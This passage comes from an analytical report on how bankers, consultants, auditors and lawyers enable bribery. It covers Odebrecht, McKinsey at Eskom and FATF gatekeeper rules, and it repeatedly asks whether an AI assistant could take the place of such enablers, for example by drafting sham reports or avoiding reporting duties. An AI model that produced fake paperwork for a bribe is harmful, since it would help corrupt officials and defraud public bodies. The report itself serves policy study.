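Odebrecht tried to destroy or hide the evidence. A senior executive told employees to delete incriminating records. At a meeting in Miami in mid-2015, a Division executive agreed to pay a high-level official in Antigua US$4 million to keep bank documents from foreign investigators. Odebrecht paid €3 million of this. In January 2016, its employees or agents destroyed the physical encryption keys to MyWebDay, making much of the system's contents inaccessible.

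The company's settlement with Brazilian prosecutors gave investigators drives holding surviving data from both systems, including detailed records of payments, intermediaries, offshore companies and recipients. Investigators used the data to check witness statements and trace the money, according to Transparency International – Brazil's *Briefing Paper on Brazil's Implementation of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026). Switzerland returned funds belonging to Roberto Gonçalves, a former Petrobras executive convicted of taking bribes from Odebrecht and other builders. US prosecutors could list individual transfers to the dollar, such as US$434,980 sent on 25 March 2010 to an account controlled by another Petrobras executive.

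The Division's size made this record almost unavoidable. Managers in a dozen countries were spending from a secret budget, and somebody had to keep track of it. The outsiders were also a weakness, because any of them could become a witness. Borin did, and Weinzierl is now cooperating with prosecutors.

### The annulled evidence

Much of this evidence is no longer usable in Brazil. On 6 September 2023, Supreme Federal Court justice José Antonio Dias Toffoli declared unusable everything obtained through Odebrecht's leniency agreement, the Brazilian settlement in which the company had confessed and handed over records, including the data from Drousys and MyWebDay. He was ruling in a case brought by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, whom Lava Jato had put in prison. Gazeta's *Toffoli afirma que prisão de Lula na Lava Jato foi 'armação'* quotes him as accusing Sergio Moro, the judge in charge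 of Lava Jato, of colluding with its prosecutors. Hackers had obtained chats between Moro and the prosecutors, which leaked in 2019.

Toffoli also held that prosecutors had obtained foreign help without going through the Brazilian authority responsible for such requests. In a later ruling he cited faults in the chain of custody of the digital files, according to La República's *Brasil anula pruebas de Odebrecht vinculadas a sobornos a Alejandro Toledo* (2026). Transparency International – Brazil disputes the point about foreign help, because the justice ministry later found formal requests on file. The organisation is not a neutral party, since Toffoli has ordered an investigation of it, which the prosecutor-general has asked him to drop.

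By September 2026, more than 100 defendants in Brazil and at least 28 people and companies in eight foreign jurisdictions had won relief, according to Freitas (2026), in *Transparência Internacional tenta reverter anulação de provas da Odebrecht*. Gonçalves got back the R$26.5 million (about US$5 million) that Switzerland had returned. Marcelo Odebrecht, the group's former chief executive, was convicted in 2016, but Toffoli annulled the proceedings against him in May 2024. In September 2024, a majority of a five-judge panel upheld the annulment but kept the criminal cases open for another court to hear. The judge who cast the deciding vote held that Odebrecht's cooperation agreement was still valid, as Gazeta's *2ª Turma do STF tem maioria para anular atos da Lava Jato* reported.

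By February 2026 the company had also paid only 6.5% of the R$2.7 billion due under its 2018 agreement with Brazil's federal government, and a provisional settlement would halve the updated debt. Toffoli had suspended an R$8.5 billion fine under the company's separate agreement with federal prosecutors.

Courts outside Brazil do not have to follow Toffoli's ruling. In August 2026 he extended it to Alejandro Toledo, a former president of Peru. A Peruvian court had sentenced Toledo in 2024 to 20 years and six months over an agreed bribe of US$35 million for a highway contract. Infobae's *Supremo de Brasil declara inválidas pruebas de Odebrecht* (2026) explains that Peruvian judges will decide for themselves how much weight to give the records, and that Peru's investigators also gathered their own evidence. Toledo's appeal is still pending. Another former president, Ollanta Humala, had won a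 similar ruling from Toffoli, and his sentence was overturned in July 2026, according to Veja's *Toffoli anula provas da Odebrecht contra mais um ex-presidente do Peru*. New evidence is harder to get because Brazil told Peru in September 2025 that it was ending all legal cooperation on Odebrecht.

The September 2023 ruling was one judge's decision, and three years later the court had heard none of the three appeals against it. An OECD review (2026) found that Brazil had fully implemented only four of 35 recommendations on foreign bribery, and the OECD's working group is still following the ruling's effects. In September 2026 thirty organisations asked the group to press the court for a hearing and to advise affected countries to request the data again from Switzerland, its original source. On 23 November the court ruled unanimously, with one justice not taking part, that Lava Jato defendants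 may keep using the hacked chats (The Rio Times, *Brazil Supreme Court Keeps Hacked Moro Chats*, 2026).

These rulings concern what evidence courts may use and how judges and prosecutors should have behaved. They do not undo Odebrecht's guilty plea in New York, which remains good evidence of how the Division worked.

### What Odebrecht could not do for itself

An AI assistant would probably have added little to the Division, which already had people who could write false contracts or plan payment routes through several countries, and had the money to hire more. It was harder to find people who could sign for an account, carry cash or let a payment through, and who could be trusted to keep quiet, so the Division kept paying nominees, couriers, agents and bankers.

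Some of the know-how came from outside. Prosecutors alleged that the Meinl bankers helped devise the sham guarantees, and bankers would know better than a construction company which services a bank might plausibly sell. An AI assistant might have suggested something similar.

Odebrecht's case is limited evidence about a small firm with a single official to pay. Odebrecht needed banks on this scale partly because it was moving hundreds of millions of dollars. The road-repair contractor with US$200,000 to pay might use cash, and he has no shadow budget to account for. He may also lack Odebrecht's expertise, in which case an AI assistant's advice could be much more useful to him.

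The Division made some payments of about that size. It paid an official in Mozambique about US$250,000 in two instalments from an offshore company, using a system it had already built for much larger bribes. The contractor would have to arrange everything for one payment. At Meinl's rate of 4.5%, the fee on his bribe would be US$9,000. He could easily afford that, but the head of a bank seems unlikely to risk prison for it.

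## McKinsey in South Africa: consultants, auditors and the value of a respected name

McKinsey, one of the world's best-known consulting firms, was already respectable, whereas Odebrecht had to pay a bank in Vienna to make its transfers look respectable. Between 2012 and 2016 McKinsey's South African subsidiary won contracts from two state companies, Transnet (ports, railways and pipelines) and Eskom (electricity). It shared the fees with small local firms, which used part of their share for bribes.

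South Africans call the wider affair state capture, meaning that people used political connections to steer public bodies for private profit. It centred on the Guptas, a business family close to Jacob Zuma, who was president from 2009 to 2018. The State Capture Commission, a judicial inquiry under Raymond Zondo, began hearing evidence in 2018 and published its reports in 2022. One volume, *The Capture of Eskom*, shows in detail how much McKinsey's name was worth inside a client.

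### A partner the client had chosen

Under South Africa's black economic empowerment rules, McKinsey's chances of winning Transnet contracts depended partly on sharing the work and fees with local firms. Transnet paid McKinsey and its local partner separately. The US Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. McKinsey and Company Africa (Pty) Ltd* (2024), describes how a bribe could be paid through that arrangement.

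In 2012 a Transnet board member suggested a local partner firm to Vikas Sagar, a senior partner at McKinsey in Johannesburg who already knew him. The board member also introduced a go-between with no apparent connection to Transnet. Sagar met the go-between in coffee shops and restaurants and often emailed him from a private address. The go-between told Sagar which rivals McKinsey faced and assured him in advance that McKinsey would win a contract about buying locomotives. Sagar understood that both men were getting part of the local firm's fees. At their urging, the firm's share grew even as it did less of the work, and by February 2014 Sagar was proposing to give it nearly half. Because Transnet paid the local firm directly, the bribe money did not have to pass through McKinsey's accounts.

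US prosecutors did not name the go-between or the local firms. The Zondo commission identified McKinsey's partner at Transnet as Regiments Capital, and the firm that replaced it at Eskom as Trillian. The commission also quoted an email that closely matches one in the US case, and in the commission's version the go-between is Salim Essa, a Gupta associate who owned most of Trillian. A Standard Bank executive testified that Regiments' directors told him the firm received 30% of a project's revenue and passed 30% of that, or 9% of the total, to Essa, who had secured the work.

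McKinsey and Regiments won seven Transnet contracts without open tender in 18 months. McKinsey staff had helped write requests for proposals for Transnet and later Eskom, and the internal memos that justified skipping a tender. According to prosecutors, some of these staff did not know about the bribes. Moonstone's *State capture* reports that Sagar's plea agreement also covers this drafting.

### What McKinsey admitted, and what it disputes

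Sagar pleaded guilty in December 2022 to conspiring to break US foreign bribery law. His plea stayed sealed until 5 December 2024, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. That day, the subsidiary McKinsey Africa entered a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors filed a charge but agreed not to pursue it if the company kept to certain terms for three years. The company formally pleaded not guilty, as BusinessTech's *R2 billion blow to major international firm for role in state capture* (2024) noted, but it admitted the core of the case. According to the admissions and court documents cited by the Justice Department in *McKinsey & Company Africa to Pay Over $122M in Connection with Bribery*, the company, acting through Sagar, agreed to pay bribes, obtained confidential information, and submitted proposals knowing that its partners would pass part of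 their fees to officials.

The penalty was US$122.85 million, compared with profits of about US$85 million from the scheme. The Justice Department agreed to credit up to half of the penalty against payments in South Africa. McKinsey accepted legal responsibility there for Sagar's crimes and agreed to pay R1.1 billion (about US$60 million). Bloomberg's *McKinsey to pay $122 million to resolve South Africa bribes case* (2024) reports that the firm had already repaid its fees in 2018 and 2021, including US$63 million to Transnet.

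The South African figures for these repayments are hard to reconcile. SAnews' *NPA reaches resolution with McKinsey South Africa* (2024) reports that prosecutors valued the tainted contracts at nearly R2 billion and said McKinsey had returned all its fees with interest. A later summary, the National Prosecuting Authority's *Corporate-Alternative Dispute Resolution*, puts the repayments to state companies at only about R1 billion.

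McKinsey (2024) maintains that Sagar hid his conduct from the firm and his colleagues and then tried to cover it up, and that the firm dismissed him soon after learning of it. The US documents support much of this account. They describe how Sagar hid his conduct from some colleagues, and they credit McKinsey for promptly reporting that he had tried to delete documents. South African prosecutors withdrew their charges against the firm in January 2025.

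The Zondo commission heard evidence that is harder to blame on one man. McKinsey started work on its largest Eskom contract in January 2016 with only an acceptance letter, after receiving advice that going ahead without the Treasury's approval would be risky. Another senior partner signed the contract around October, months after Eskom had cancelled it, and backdated his signature to 11 January. McKinsey then sent another invoice, which Eskom paid. The commission accused Eskom executives of colluding with people at Trillian and McKinsey. A commission of inquiry is not a criminal court, though, and none of this proves that anyone at McKinsey besides Sagar knew about the bribes. TimesLIVE's *How Zondo let McKinsey off the hook* (2022), an opinion piece, argued that the commission had been too lenient.

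Sagar was a knowing enabler, and some colleagues who drafted papers for him were unwitting ones. McKinsey was at least careless, since it began working with Trillian before it had finished checking who owned the company.

### Two employees and an invoice for R30.6 million

Essa had tried to sell Regiments' services to Eskom in 2014 without McKinsey. Tsholo Molefe, then Eskom's finance chief, thought the work was overpriced and that her own staff could do it. She resisted pressure to sign, and Regiments ended up with a R1 million desk study. Between April 2016 and February 2017, Eskom paid Trillian about R595 million for work connected to McKinsey's contracts.

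Eskom's leadership had also changed. Eskom had suspended Molefe in March 2015, and executives who had worked with McKinsey and Regiments at Transnet had taken over the top jobs. But McKinsey's name gave them an argument to put to the board. When they asked the board to approve a planning contract without a tender, they argued that only McKinsey had the necessary insight into the business. Three months earlier, Eskom's internal consulting unit had advised that other firms could also do the work on the larger programme.

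Trillian sent Eskom an invoice for R30.6 million (about US$2 million) for a share of that planning contract. The Trillian subsidiary that issued it had two employees, neither of whom had done billable work for Eskom at the time. In a covering letter, Trillian presented itself as McKinsey's preferred partner and asked Eskom to pay it directly. The letter carried the electronic signature of the subsidiary's chief executive, Bianca Goodson, who testified that she had not drafted it.

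On 9 February 2016 Sagar wrote to Eskom on McKinsey's behalf. He described Trillian as McKinsey's subcontractor and authorised Eskom to pay it, provided McKinsey first confirmed in writing that it was satisfied with the work. McKinsey later disowned the letter as misleading. It never gave the confirmation, so Prish Govender, an Eskom project manager, held back the invoice. Govender said he supported it in April after a superior said he would approve it anyway. The National Treasury's *Forensic investigation relating to the appointment of McKinsey, Regiments and Trillian* (2018) found Eskom's payments to Trillian irregular because Eskom had no contract with Trillian.

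McKinsey had rejected Trillian by the time Eskom paid. Its global risk committee had concluded that it did not know enough about who owned the company, and McKinsey told Eskom so on 30 March. According to the commission, Sagar, a McKinsey partner, knew that Essa was behind Trillian, so he could have told the committee. McKinsey still acted as a gatekeeper and refused a client on the right grounds, although its staff kept working alongside Trillian's until June.

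The refusal cost Trillian very little. Eskom's executives cancelled the main contract, which the commission attributed to their disappointment over Trillian. They then arranged settlement payments of almost R1.6 billion (about US$120 million), of which Trillian received R565 million. In their submission to the board's tender committee, they requested a sum "inclusive of payment to the BBBEE partner" (black economic empowerment partner), although McKinsey no longer had one. As far as the commission could tell, nobody on the committee asked who the partner was. Trillian was still benefiting from its supposed connection to McKinsey more than four months after McKinsey had ended it.

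Eskom also ignored one respected firm's advice and misused the name of another. The consultancy Oliver Wyman, which Eskom hired to check the amounts due, recommended a legal review before any further payment. On 13 December 2016 the tender committee heard that the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr had completed such a review and favoured a settlement. The official who put this claim in the committee's papers later admitted that it was untrue. Eskom paid Trillian another R153 million a week after the meeting. The law firm's final advice, that the main terms of the contract appeared to have lapsed, reached Eskom on 28 February 2017, six days after the last payments.

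### KPMG, Bain and Isabel dos Santos's advisers

Other professional firms besides McKinsey were involved in the affair. Good Governance Africa's *Policy Discussion Paper for the Enhancing Accountability Programme* (2026) lists advisers, auditors and consultants among the private businesses that enabled state capture.

KPMG's South African firm audited Gupta companies for about 15 years. One of them, Linkway Trading, recorded the costs of a lavish family wedding in 2013 as business expenses, and KPMG approved its accounts. In September 2017 KPMG announced that an internal investigation had found no crime by its staff but that the work had fallen well short of its standards. Its South African chief executive and other leaders resigned, and the auditors' regulator later struck off the partner responsible for the Linkway audit. KPMG also withdrew the conclusions of a report on an alleged "rogue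 unit" at the tax authority, which politicians had used against officials there, and offered to repay its R23 million fee. Nobody has shown that the report was part of a bribery scheme, but like an audit opinion, it was influential because readers assumed that KPMG had checked what it said.

Bain, an American consultancy, earned about R164 million for work on restructuring the same tax authority. Before the contract, its local head had met Zuma repeatedly and had also met the man Zuma then put in charge of the authority. An inquiry under Judge Robert Nugent, and later the Zondo commission, concluded that Bain had helped to damage the authority. Bain apologised and repaid the fees with interest, but denied deliberately supporting state capture. In 2022 South Africa's Treasury barred Bain from public contracts for ten years.

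The Luanda Leaks, which ICIJ published in January 2020, concerned Isabel dos Santos, a daughter of Angola's former president. She allegedly moved state money through a network of 400 companies in 41 countries, according to Transparency International's *How enablers facilitate illicit financial flows*. PwC audited and advised many of her companies. Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey also worked for her businesses or for Sonangol, the state oil company, while she chaired it.

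PwC stopped working for dos Santos's companies and opened an inquiry, and its head of tax in Portugal stepped down. Boston Consulting Group said it had checked how it would be paid before it started work. McKinsey called the allegations concerning and said it no longer worked for her. In 2023, Portuguese authorities searched the offices of consulting firms she had used, looking for documents that could help Angolan investigators, though the searches were not findings against the firms. Dos Santos denies wrongdoing.

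Firms like these are a small minority of the enablers in the public record. Transparency International found 87 professionals outside the financial sector in 78 African cases of suspected or confirmed corruption or hidden wealth. Only three were business consultancies and four were accountants or audit firms, compared with 42 lawyers or law firms and 26 company formation agents. Many of the cases came from leaked files of formation agents, which makes formation agents look more common and consultants rarer than they are. A consultancy is also unlikely to appear in such files if it contributed its reputation while someone else handled the offshore companies.

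### A report that nobody signs

A board member, banker or auditor usually cannot tell whether advice was worth R30 million, so it is easier to look at who gave it. When McKinsey has the contract or KPMG has approved the accounts, people can assume that somebody competent has already asked the awkward questions. This is usually reasonable, because such firms have a lot to lose. McKinsey's penalty was larger than its profit from the scheme, and the KPMG partner lost his profession.

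An AI assistant could have written much of the paperwork in these cases, including the tender requests and the memos that justified avoiding a tender. The McKinsey staff who worked on those papers without knowing about the bribes were in much the same position as an assistant would be, because the drafting looked ordinary and they did not know what it was for.

But good writing by an AI system does not make a report more credible to a bank. The company that made the system does not vouch for what a user does with it, and will not answer questions from the bank's compliance department. Audit laws generally require a registered auditor to sign the opinion. The contractor in the road-repair example could sign an AI-written report himself, but it would carry only as much weight as his own word. Putting a famous firm's name on it would be forgery, which one phone call to the firm could expose.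 At Eskom, however, nobody on the tender committee seems to have called Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr, and the officials who misused its name had not needed a forged report.

Small payments may not need a famous name. A builder with a dozen employees would look odd hiring McKinsey. His auditor, if he has one, will probably want an agreement, an invoice and some sign that the consultant did something. A 60-page market study used to be expensive to fake, but an AI assistant can now write one in minutes. Trillian's invoice is weak evidence that thin paperwork is enough for large sums, because the executives who pushed it through wanted Trillian to have the money. A small firm's bookkeeper or bank has no such motive, but may be too busy to look. A famous name is more likely to be unnecessary for a bribe of US$5,000 than for the US$200,000 in the example, which would stand out in a small builder's books.

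Reports such as market studies may also lose their value as evidence when any client can produce one in minutes. An auditor who knows this has good reason to ask to speak to the consultant who supposedly wrote the report, but an auditor paid US$5,000 may decide that the call is not worth the time.

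## The duties placed on enablers, and how seldom they are enforced

An auditor who skips a phone call to save time may be breaking the law, depending on the country and the job. Countries generally base their anti-money-laundering duties on the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The Recommendations are not a treaty, but FATF evaluates countries against them and publishes a list of those with serious weaknesses, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there. Since 2003, FATF has required its members to apply the Recommendations to lawyers, accountants, company formation agents and estate agents.

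### Which jobs carry a duty

Recommendation 22 requires lawyers, notaries, accountants and company formation agents to carry out customer due diligence, keep records, and take extra care with people in prominent public positions and their families and associates, but only for particular tasks. The duties apply to lawyers, notaries and accountants when they help a client buy or sell property, manage the client's money or bank accounts, raise capital for a company, set up or run companies and trusts, or buy and sell a business. They apply to company formation agents when they form a company, act as trustee, or supply a director, a nominee shareholder or a registered address.

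Recommendation 23 adds a duty to report suspicious transactions, forbids telling the client about the reports, and requires internal controls such as staff training. Under Recommendation 28, each country must have someone supervise these professionals and punish those who don't comply. The supervisor can be the profession's own membership body.

In the road-repair example, the formation agent who creates the official's shell company has all of these duties. The lawyer who only drafts the consultancy agreement probably has none, because ordinary commercial contracts are not on FATF's list. Management consultants are not on it either, so the standards would not have required McKinsey to report anything about Trillian. Some countries go further than FATF asks, but lawyers often have no duty to report when they do paperwork, which is the work an AI assistant could most easily take over. A lawyer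 can still refuse to do it, and commits a crime by knowingly helping with a bribe.

Legal professional privilege further narrows the duty to report. Lawyers do not have to report what they learn while working out a client's legal position or representing the client in a dispute, and FATF leaves each country to decide where privilege ends. FATF also does not count a lawyer's attempt to talk a client out of a crime as tipping off.

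### High scores and large gaps

FATF's *Horizontal Review of Gatekeepers' Technical Compliance Related to Corruption* (July 2024) checked whether its members had put these rules into law. It gave 35 countries and territories a percentage score for selected parts of the three Recommendations. The average was 74%, and 22 of the 35 scored above 80%. Luxembourg and Portugal scored 100%.

Seven members scored below 50%, and together they account for 50.89% of world GDP. Australia, China and the United States scored zero, because none of them applied the rules to any of the four professions. South Korea scored 5%, Israel 27%, Brazil 42% and Mexico 48%.

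On paper, lawyers face rules about as strict as those for the other professions, with the averages for all four between 73% and 77%. Countries that regulate these professions generally include lawyers. The weakest item in the review was supervisors' powers, at 60%. Company formation agents had the lowest score of any profession for customer due diligence, 63%, although hiding owners is the main risk in their trade.

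FATF's desk review compared legal texts and did not examine whether anyone obeyed them. A country with a well-drafted law could score 100% even if its lawyers ignored it. The review also covered only FATF members, so it left out Panama, Seychelles and the British Virgin Islands, where Mossack Fonseca formed most of its companies.

FATF's full country evaluations do try to judge results, and they are much less favourable. Its 2022 summary of 120 countries found that gatekeepers generally had a poor or very poor understanding of the risks they faced. FATF has since begun grading the supervision of non-financial professions separately. *Unfinished Business*, an article from the London security think tank RUSI, reports that no country had earned the top grade, "high", by September 2026. Singapore had reached the next grade down, and most of the others were only "moderate".

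### Four places at the end of 2026

Solicitors and accountants in Britain have had reporting duties for over twenty years, and the government is now changing who enforces them. At present 22 professional bodies, from the Bar Council to the Institute of Chartered Accountants, supervise their own members, and the tax authority supervises everyone else. In October 2025 the government decided to move all of this supervision to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which already supervises banks. The bill to do this had passed the House of Lords and had its second reading in the Commons on 10 November 2026, according to RUSI's *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* (2026). According to Mondaq's *FCA AML Supervision Reform*, the change will start in late 2028, finish in about 2030 and affect around 60,000 businesses.

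HM Treasury's *Anti-Money Laundering/Counter Terrorist-Financing (AML/CTF) Supervision Reform* (2026) explains that the FCA will keep a public register of these firms and apply "fit and proper" tests to their owners and managers. The FCA will also be able to give firms direct orders. But the Treasury has decided, for now, not to require that supervisors see the suspicious transaction reports their firms send. The solicitor Binns points out in *Square Pegs, Round Holes* (2026) that the duty to report also comes from separate criminal laws, which the FCA will not enforce against these firms. A law firm that checks its clients properly but never reports any of them might therefore satisfy its new supervisor.

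Britain has also tightened its company register. Since November 2025, new company directors and owners have had to prove their identity to Companies House, and existing ones had 12 months to do so, according to Moody's *An overview of UK AML reform for professional services firms*. This makes it harder to register a company under an invented name. It does much less to prevent the use of nominees, who are real people and can prove their identity, and it may even make willing nominees more valuable.

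The European Union is replacing its anti-money-laundering directives, which each country wrote into national law differently, with a single rulebook. The main regulation, adopted in 2024, is due to apply directly in every member state from July 2027. A new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt will directly supervise some of the riskiest financial firms. Lawyers and accountants will stay under national supervisors, often their own professional bodies, and the authority will oversee those supervisors.

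Australia's zero is out of date because its parliament extended the rules to lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company formation agents in late 2024, with duties beginning in July 2026. It is too early to tell how well these professions and businesses comply. The reform hardly changes FATF's figure for world GDP, most of which comes from the United States and China.

RUSI notes that the United States still does not supervise lawyers or accountants for money laundering. American lawyers can go to prison for knowingly laundering money, but they have no general duty to identify a client's beneficial owner or report suspicions. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed the ENABLERS Act, which would have brought some of these professions under anti-money-laundering rules, but the Senate did not pass it.

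Congress tried another approach in 2021 by requiring most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury lifted that requirement for every company formed in the United States, keeping it only for foreign companies that register to do business there. An official who wants an American shell company therefore does not have to name himself to the federal government, and the agent who forms it has no federal duty to ask who owns it. Because there is no official check on ownership at that stage, an AI agent that filled in the form instead would not be bypassing one.

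### Inspections and fines in Britain

Britain scored well in FATF's review and publishes unusually detailed figures, so it is a good test of how strictly a country with the right laws enforces them. The Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) checks the work of the 22 professional bodies. In one year, these bodies carried out 2,663 desk reviews and 1,557 visits, enough to reach about 10% of the firms and practitioners they supervise (OPBAS, 2026). OPBAS thought this compared well with other supervisors.

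OPBAS was more critical of what professional bodies did after an inspection. Some preferred what OPBAS called "assisted compliance", which means helping a member fix a breach instead of punishing it. In the more extreme cases, a body might give a firm a template for the risk assessment that the firm should have written itself. One accountancy body found that a member could not prove it had checked its clients. The body then reviewed about 1% of the member's client risk assessments and accepted the member's word that it had fixed the problem. FCA's *OPBAS identifies areas where anti-money laundering supervisors can improve* attributes part of the problem to the fact that the firms these bodies are supposed to discipline are also their members.

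In 2023–24 the accountancy bodies imposed 201 fines, averaging £1,892. The legal bodies imposed 39, averaging £12,073, and cancelled one membership. These fines came to about £851,000. All British supervisors, including those for banks, imposed £41.5 million in fines that year, according to The Paypers' *Treasury report reveals scale and direction of UK AML supervision*, so lawyers and accountants accounted for about 2% of the total. Some of the bodies had trouble collecting the money.

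The FCA may be stricter, but its own record is mixed. Spotlight on Corruption, a British campaign group that supports the reform, points out that the FCA's penalties fell by 78% in five years.

Professionals also send few reports. The British authorities received 866,616 suspicious transaction reports (called suspicious activity reports in Britain) in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. The legal sector sent 3,392 of them, accountants and tax advisers about 6,060, and businesses that described themselves as trust or company service providers 176, which together make up about 1.1% of the total.

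Lawyers could file a low share of reports without ignoring crime, because banks handle millions of payments and use software to flag unusual ones, while a solicitor might deal with a few dozen clients a year. Still, the legal sector sent fewer than one report for every two firms, and accountants sent about one for every six. Lawyers' reports have at least risen from 2,419 the year before, according to Today's Conveyancer's *‘Concerning divergence’ in property crime detection*.

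Many of the solicitors who reported a client were seeking to continue the work. Of their 2,189 reports through the main system, 1,286 also asked for a defence against a money laundering charge. If the agency agrees, or does not object in time, the solicitor can go ahead with the transaction, so a report can allow work for a corrupt client to continue.

### What happened to the enablers in 78 African cases

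Fines for missing risk assessments show little about what happens to professionals who turn up in corruption cases. Two studies for the anti-corruption group Transparency International looked at that directly. *Loophole Masters* (Freigang and Martini, 2023) compiled the 78 African cases mentioned earlier, in which lawyers and law firms made up 42 of the 87 enablers. The money came from 33 countries. Some of the 87 probably knew what they were helping with, others may have been careless, and some may have followed every rule that applied to them at the time.

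In 88% of the instances in which an enabler took part in a case, the client was based abroad. In 46%, the enabler also provided the service outside the country that regulated them, as when a Swiss firm created a company in the British Virgin Islands. Freigang and Martini note that professionals report suspicions only to the authorities where they are based. A Swiss adviser could therefore obey the law in full, and the police in the official's own country might never hear about the suspicion.

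The second study, Transparency International's *Enabler Accountability*, revisited the same 78 cases in 2026 to see whether anyone had acted against the enablers. It found measures against only 18% of them. That figure covers anything from a supervisor's warning to a criminal investigation, including investigations that the authorities later dropped.

The 18% of enablers who had faced a measure are 19 of the 103 counted in the later study, not of the 87 in the earlier one. Both studies covered the same cases, so the extra 16 probably come from counting individual professionals separately from their firms. The later study also counted each appearance of an enabler in a case, which gave 146 appearances because some enablers worked on several cases. Anti-Corruption Portal's *TI Working Paper* (2026) reports no public sign of action in 75% of these appearances. Percentages from the two studies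 are therefore not directly comparable.

Criminal cases rarely succeeded. At least 11 enablers faced some criminal measure, but only three of the 146 appearances ended in successful enforcement. Prosecutors had to show that the money came from a crime, that the enabler was connected to the scheme and, in many cases, that the enabler knew where the money came from. The founders of Mossack Fonseca were acquitted partly because prosecutors had not proved such knowledge. FATF argues that weak regulation makes knowledge harder to prove, since professionals who never had to ask about the money can more easily say they did not know.

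Supervisors have an easier task because they only need to show that the professional skipped a required check. Enablers had, or presumably had, anti-money-laundering duties in 67 of the 146 appearances, and supervisors took action in 16 of those, or 24%. This is a fairer measure of enforcement than the 18% because it leaves out work that no supervisor had the power to punish. In the remaining appearances, more than half of the total, the enabler seems to have had no such duty, or none that the researchers could establish.

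These figures don't measure how often guilty professionals escape punishment. Some of the 103 did nothing wrong, and a supervisor may have warned others privately. But the authorities' choice of targets is hard to defend. They were more likely to act against enablers whom journalists had exposed through leaks. In 11 cases, nobody had acted against the enablers even though a court had confirmed the corruption, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Transparency International Releases Paper on Enabler Accountability* (2026).

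### Should lawyers report their own clients?

Lawyers' associations have resisted reporting duties more than any other profession has, mainly on the grounds that such duties undermine clients' trust. They argue that a client who fears being reported will leave out the awkward facts, and his lawyer will then lose the chance to talk him out of the crime. They also argue that a lawyer cannot be loyal to a client while gathering evidence for the state, which may be the client's opponent.

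Canada's Supreme Court largely accepted the point about loyalty in 2015. It struck down rules that required lawyers to collect information on their clients and let officials search law offices for it. The court found that the rules did not protect privilege well enough and undermined lawyers' commitment to their clients' causes. Canadian law societies set their own rules on identifying clients instead.

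The American Bar Association has also opposed federal reporting duties, but it accepts that lawyers should turn some clients away, the role Kraakman calls the bouncer. In 2023 it changed its model rules of conduct, which each state can adopt or alter, to require lawyers to look into the facts before taking on a client and to turn away anyone who insists on using their services for a crime.

British lawyers already have to report, so their current argument is narrower and concerns how the FCA would supervise them. Many respondents to the Treasury worried that two regulators could investigate a firm over the same breach. Mondaq's *AML/CTF Supervision Reform* reports that they called the FCA's proposed test of character "unnecessary, duplicative, and incompatible" with existing checks. Binns worries that the FCA may pursue the priorities of the government of the day, and says solicitors will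 have to insist on what the law requires.

FATF replies that most of its members have imposed these duties on lawyers without damaging privilege. But its review examined whether countries had passed the laws, which cannot show whether clients still speak freely. The bar associations tend to argue from principle rather than evidence. Solicitors in Britain have had to report for two decades, which should be long enough for evidence to appear if their clients had stopped confiding in them.

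A better reply is that the reporting duty mostly covers work that any formation agent could do. Someone who forms a company or lends his name as a director is not giving legal advice, even if he has a law degree. The European Court of Human Rights relied on this distinction in 2012, when it rejected a French lawyer's challenge to the duty. The court noted that the duty did not apply to defending clients, and that French lawyers sent their reports to the head of their bar, who could filter out privileged material before anything reached the state.

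The distinction works less well for advice given before a transaction. Suppose the official in the road-repair case asks a lawyer whether he would have to declare a company owned by his brother. Privilege would normally protect that conversation because it is legal advice. If the lawyer then forms the company, the reporting duty may apply to that work, even though much of the lawyer's suspicion came from the protected conversation. Bar associations have a good argument about the advice but a rather poor one about forming the company.

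### How much an AI assistant would let a client avoid

Professionals face little risk of punishment. In Britain the professional bodies imposed 240 fines in 2023–24 among roughly 41,400 firms and practitioners, or about one for every 170. The average fine for accountants was about US$2,400, which is within the range of prices that formation agents quoted in *The Puppet Masters* for a single anonymous shell company. A firm that sold a few such companies a year without asking questions would probably earn more from them than it lost in fines. Someone who knowingly launders money risks prison, but the African cases suggest that imprisonment is also rare.

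These numbers matter less to the client than to the professional. An honest accountant will refuse to provide a sham invoice whether or not a supervisor is likely to visit, and the contractor cannot be sure his accountant is honest until he asks for one. Undercover tests, in which researchers pose as suspicious-looking clients, give a better idea of how often professionals refuse.

Rich clients can reduce this risk by asking around. Someone at Odebrecht knew which bankers would help, and several sanctioned Russians found the same small London firm. The contractor has perhaps one accountant, who also knows his family and his competitors. Having to ask may deter the contractor much more than one would expect from the reporting statistics, so he would gain more than Odebrecht from an assistant he could ask in private. How much more depends partly on whether the assistant refuses and whether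 its maker has a duty to report him.

Whether a contractor avoids a reporting duty by replacing a lawyer with an AI assistant also depends on the country. American lawyers have no general duty to report suspicions, so there is none to avoid. In Britain, and in Australia since July 2026, he might avoid one if he wanted a company formed, but probably not if he only wanted a contract drafted.

If the contractor used an AI assistant instead of a lawyer, he would still have to send US$200,000 through a bank, from an account in his firm's name to a company that has never traded. The bank's software can flag that payment no matter who wrote the agreement behind it. Banks, building societies and payment firms sent more than 85% of Britain's suspicious transaction reports in 2024–25.

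## Undercover tests of whether lawyers, formation agents and banks refuse

Refusals seldom leave a public record, so the best evidence of them comes from undercover tests by researchers and campaigners.

### Thirteen law firms and an invented minister

In mid-2014 an investigator for the anti-corruption group Global Witness phoned 50 New York law firms experienced in protecting private assets. He met 16 lawyers at 13 of the firms and secretly filmed them, according to CBS News' *Anonymous, Inc* (2016), which broadcast some of the footage. Calling himself Ralph Kayser, he claimed to represent a minister from a poor West African country. He said companies that wanted mining rights there had paid the minister millions of dollars, and the minister now wanted a Manhattan townhouse, a private jet and a yacht without his name on any of them.

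In *Lowering the Bar* (2016), Global Witness explains that it wanted the story to sound corrupt. The investigator used phrases such as "black money", and in two meetings he said plainly that the money came from bribes.

Lawyers at 12 of the 13 firms still suggested using anonymous companies or trusts to hide what the minister owned. One lawyer, Jeffrey Herrmann, refused on the spot, saying that American law prohibits bribing foreign officials. A second firm declined by email after the meeting.

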